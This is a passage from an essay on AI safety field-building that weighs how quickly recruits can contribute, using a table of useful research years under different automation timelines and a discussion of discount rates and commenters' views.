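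The multiplier can also add people without producing any research, if every recruit becomes a recruiter. *Thoughts on the meta trap* belongs to an older debate about promoting effective altruism in the abstract, in the hope that the people it attracts will later do good projects. All the value of such work comes from those projects. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that researchers should spend more of their time helping with field-building. A researcher who mentors one day a week still produces research, and probably knows better than a full-time recruiter what the field needs.

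### How soon recruits can contribute

Some successful careers in AI safety started slowly. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015, seven years before he began AI safety research. Others moved much faster. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had three weeks to learn the material for a machine learning bootcamp before helping to teach it. He planned to stay for three days but stayed for six weeks, then became an intern at Redwood Research.

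A seven-year delay matters little in a thirty-year career but could keep the investment from paying off if AI takes over most research in the next few years. People who follow the field closely disagree by more than a decade about when that might happen. The table below shows how many useful years someone recruited at the start of 2027 would have if human research lost its value at the end of a given year. The eight-year delay for an undergraduate who takes a doctorate comes from the Center for AI Safety, and the other delays are rough assumptions.

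| Recruit | Years to first useful work | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional with relevant skills | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Undergraduate who starts research quickly | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Undergraduate who finishes a degree and a fellowship | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Undergraduate who takes a doctorate | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| School student who finishes a degree | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

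If each additional researcher costs $400,000, a year of a professional's work costs about $114,000 when counting only work done before 2030, and $30,000 when counting work done before 2040. For a school student, a year of work costs $50,000 with the 2040 cutoff, and the money buys no work before 2030.

Research will probably lose its value gradually and at an unknown time, so a sudden cutoff is too simple. The Center's 20% annual discount is one way to allow for this. It is equivalent to a 20% chance each year that further research becomes worthless, and it makes even an endless career worth only five years of work at today's value. Work that starts after one year keeps 80% of its value, and work that starts after six years keeps 26%. The Center chose 20% mainly because early researchers can shape a field while it is small, and thought 30% was also plausible.

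Some people would discount in the opposite direction, because the most useful safety research may require studying more advanced AI models. If research became 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today would be worth less than a quarter of a year of research done eight years from now. Under the Center's discount, it would be worth about six years of that later research. This disagreement alone changes the value of a future doctoral graduate by a factor of about 26. Models have advanced a great deal since the Center published its estimates in 2023, so there is less reason to wait than there was then, though later models will presumably be better still.

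### Will newcomers keep up with AI?

Even a recruit who starts quickly may be too late to be useful. In early 2026, a commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that about half of the people who took up AI safety in the following year would "forever lag behind frontier AI systems" in research ability. The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts by 2028 and already favored putting less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

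The argument requires only that AI improve faster than a beginner does, not that it replace every researcher. If an undergraduate needs two years to reach the level of today's AI research agents, and the agents have improved further by then, a senior researcher will have little reason to supervise her instead of running more agents. Organisations already give AI some of the tasks that beginners used to do.

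Others in the discussion replied that newcomers often contribute much sooner than that. One had seen many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, and thought short timelines counted mainly against programs for high-school students. Another added that even school students sometimes do so in under a year. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, similarly told Bergal that the field seems better off each year because of field-building from that year or the one before.

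These are impressions, and people tend to remember the newcomers who made an immediate difference. Nobody in the discussion said how many took three years or never contributed. A program could find out from its own records by measuring the time from first contact to first paid post for everyone it admitted, including those who never got one.

AI agents may also now let newcomers run serious experiments that once required years of programming experience. That shortens training, but newcomers may still add nothing, since experienced researchers can use the same agents. The original commenter accepted that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute, but expected that AI would soon be able to take over managing AI agents too, at least from people with little knowledge of AI safety. If so, newcomers will be most useful when they bring judgement or knowledge that the agents and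 their present supervisors lack.

The other main reply was that people in AI safety do most of their good outside their research. The person who made it thought that most current alignment research is useless, and saw more value in helping people understand what is at stake and in tools that help governments and companies coordinate. The first commenter agreed that the argument about lagging behind applies much less to policy and communication, but pointed out that newcomers who can't contribute to research may find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators.

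Policy work is less exposed to automation partly because much of it depends on trust and authority. A minister may want advice from someone she knows, and a civil servant can sign off a decision that an AI system has no legal power to make. An AI system that writes better briefings than a junior adviser does not automatically get the adviser's access. But trust takes time to build, and a graduate who joins a ministry in 2027 may have little influence by 2030. If the next few years are decisive, an official who already has the minister's confidence and spends three months learning about AI could be a better recruit than a student of policy or machine learning.
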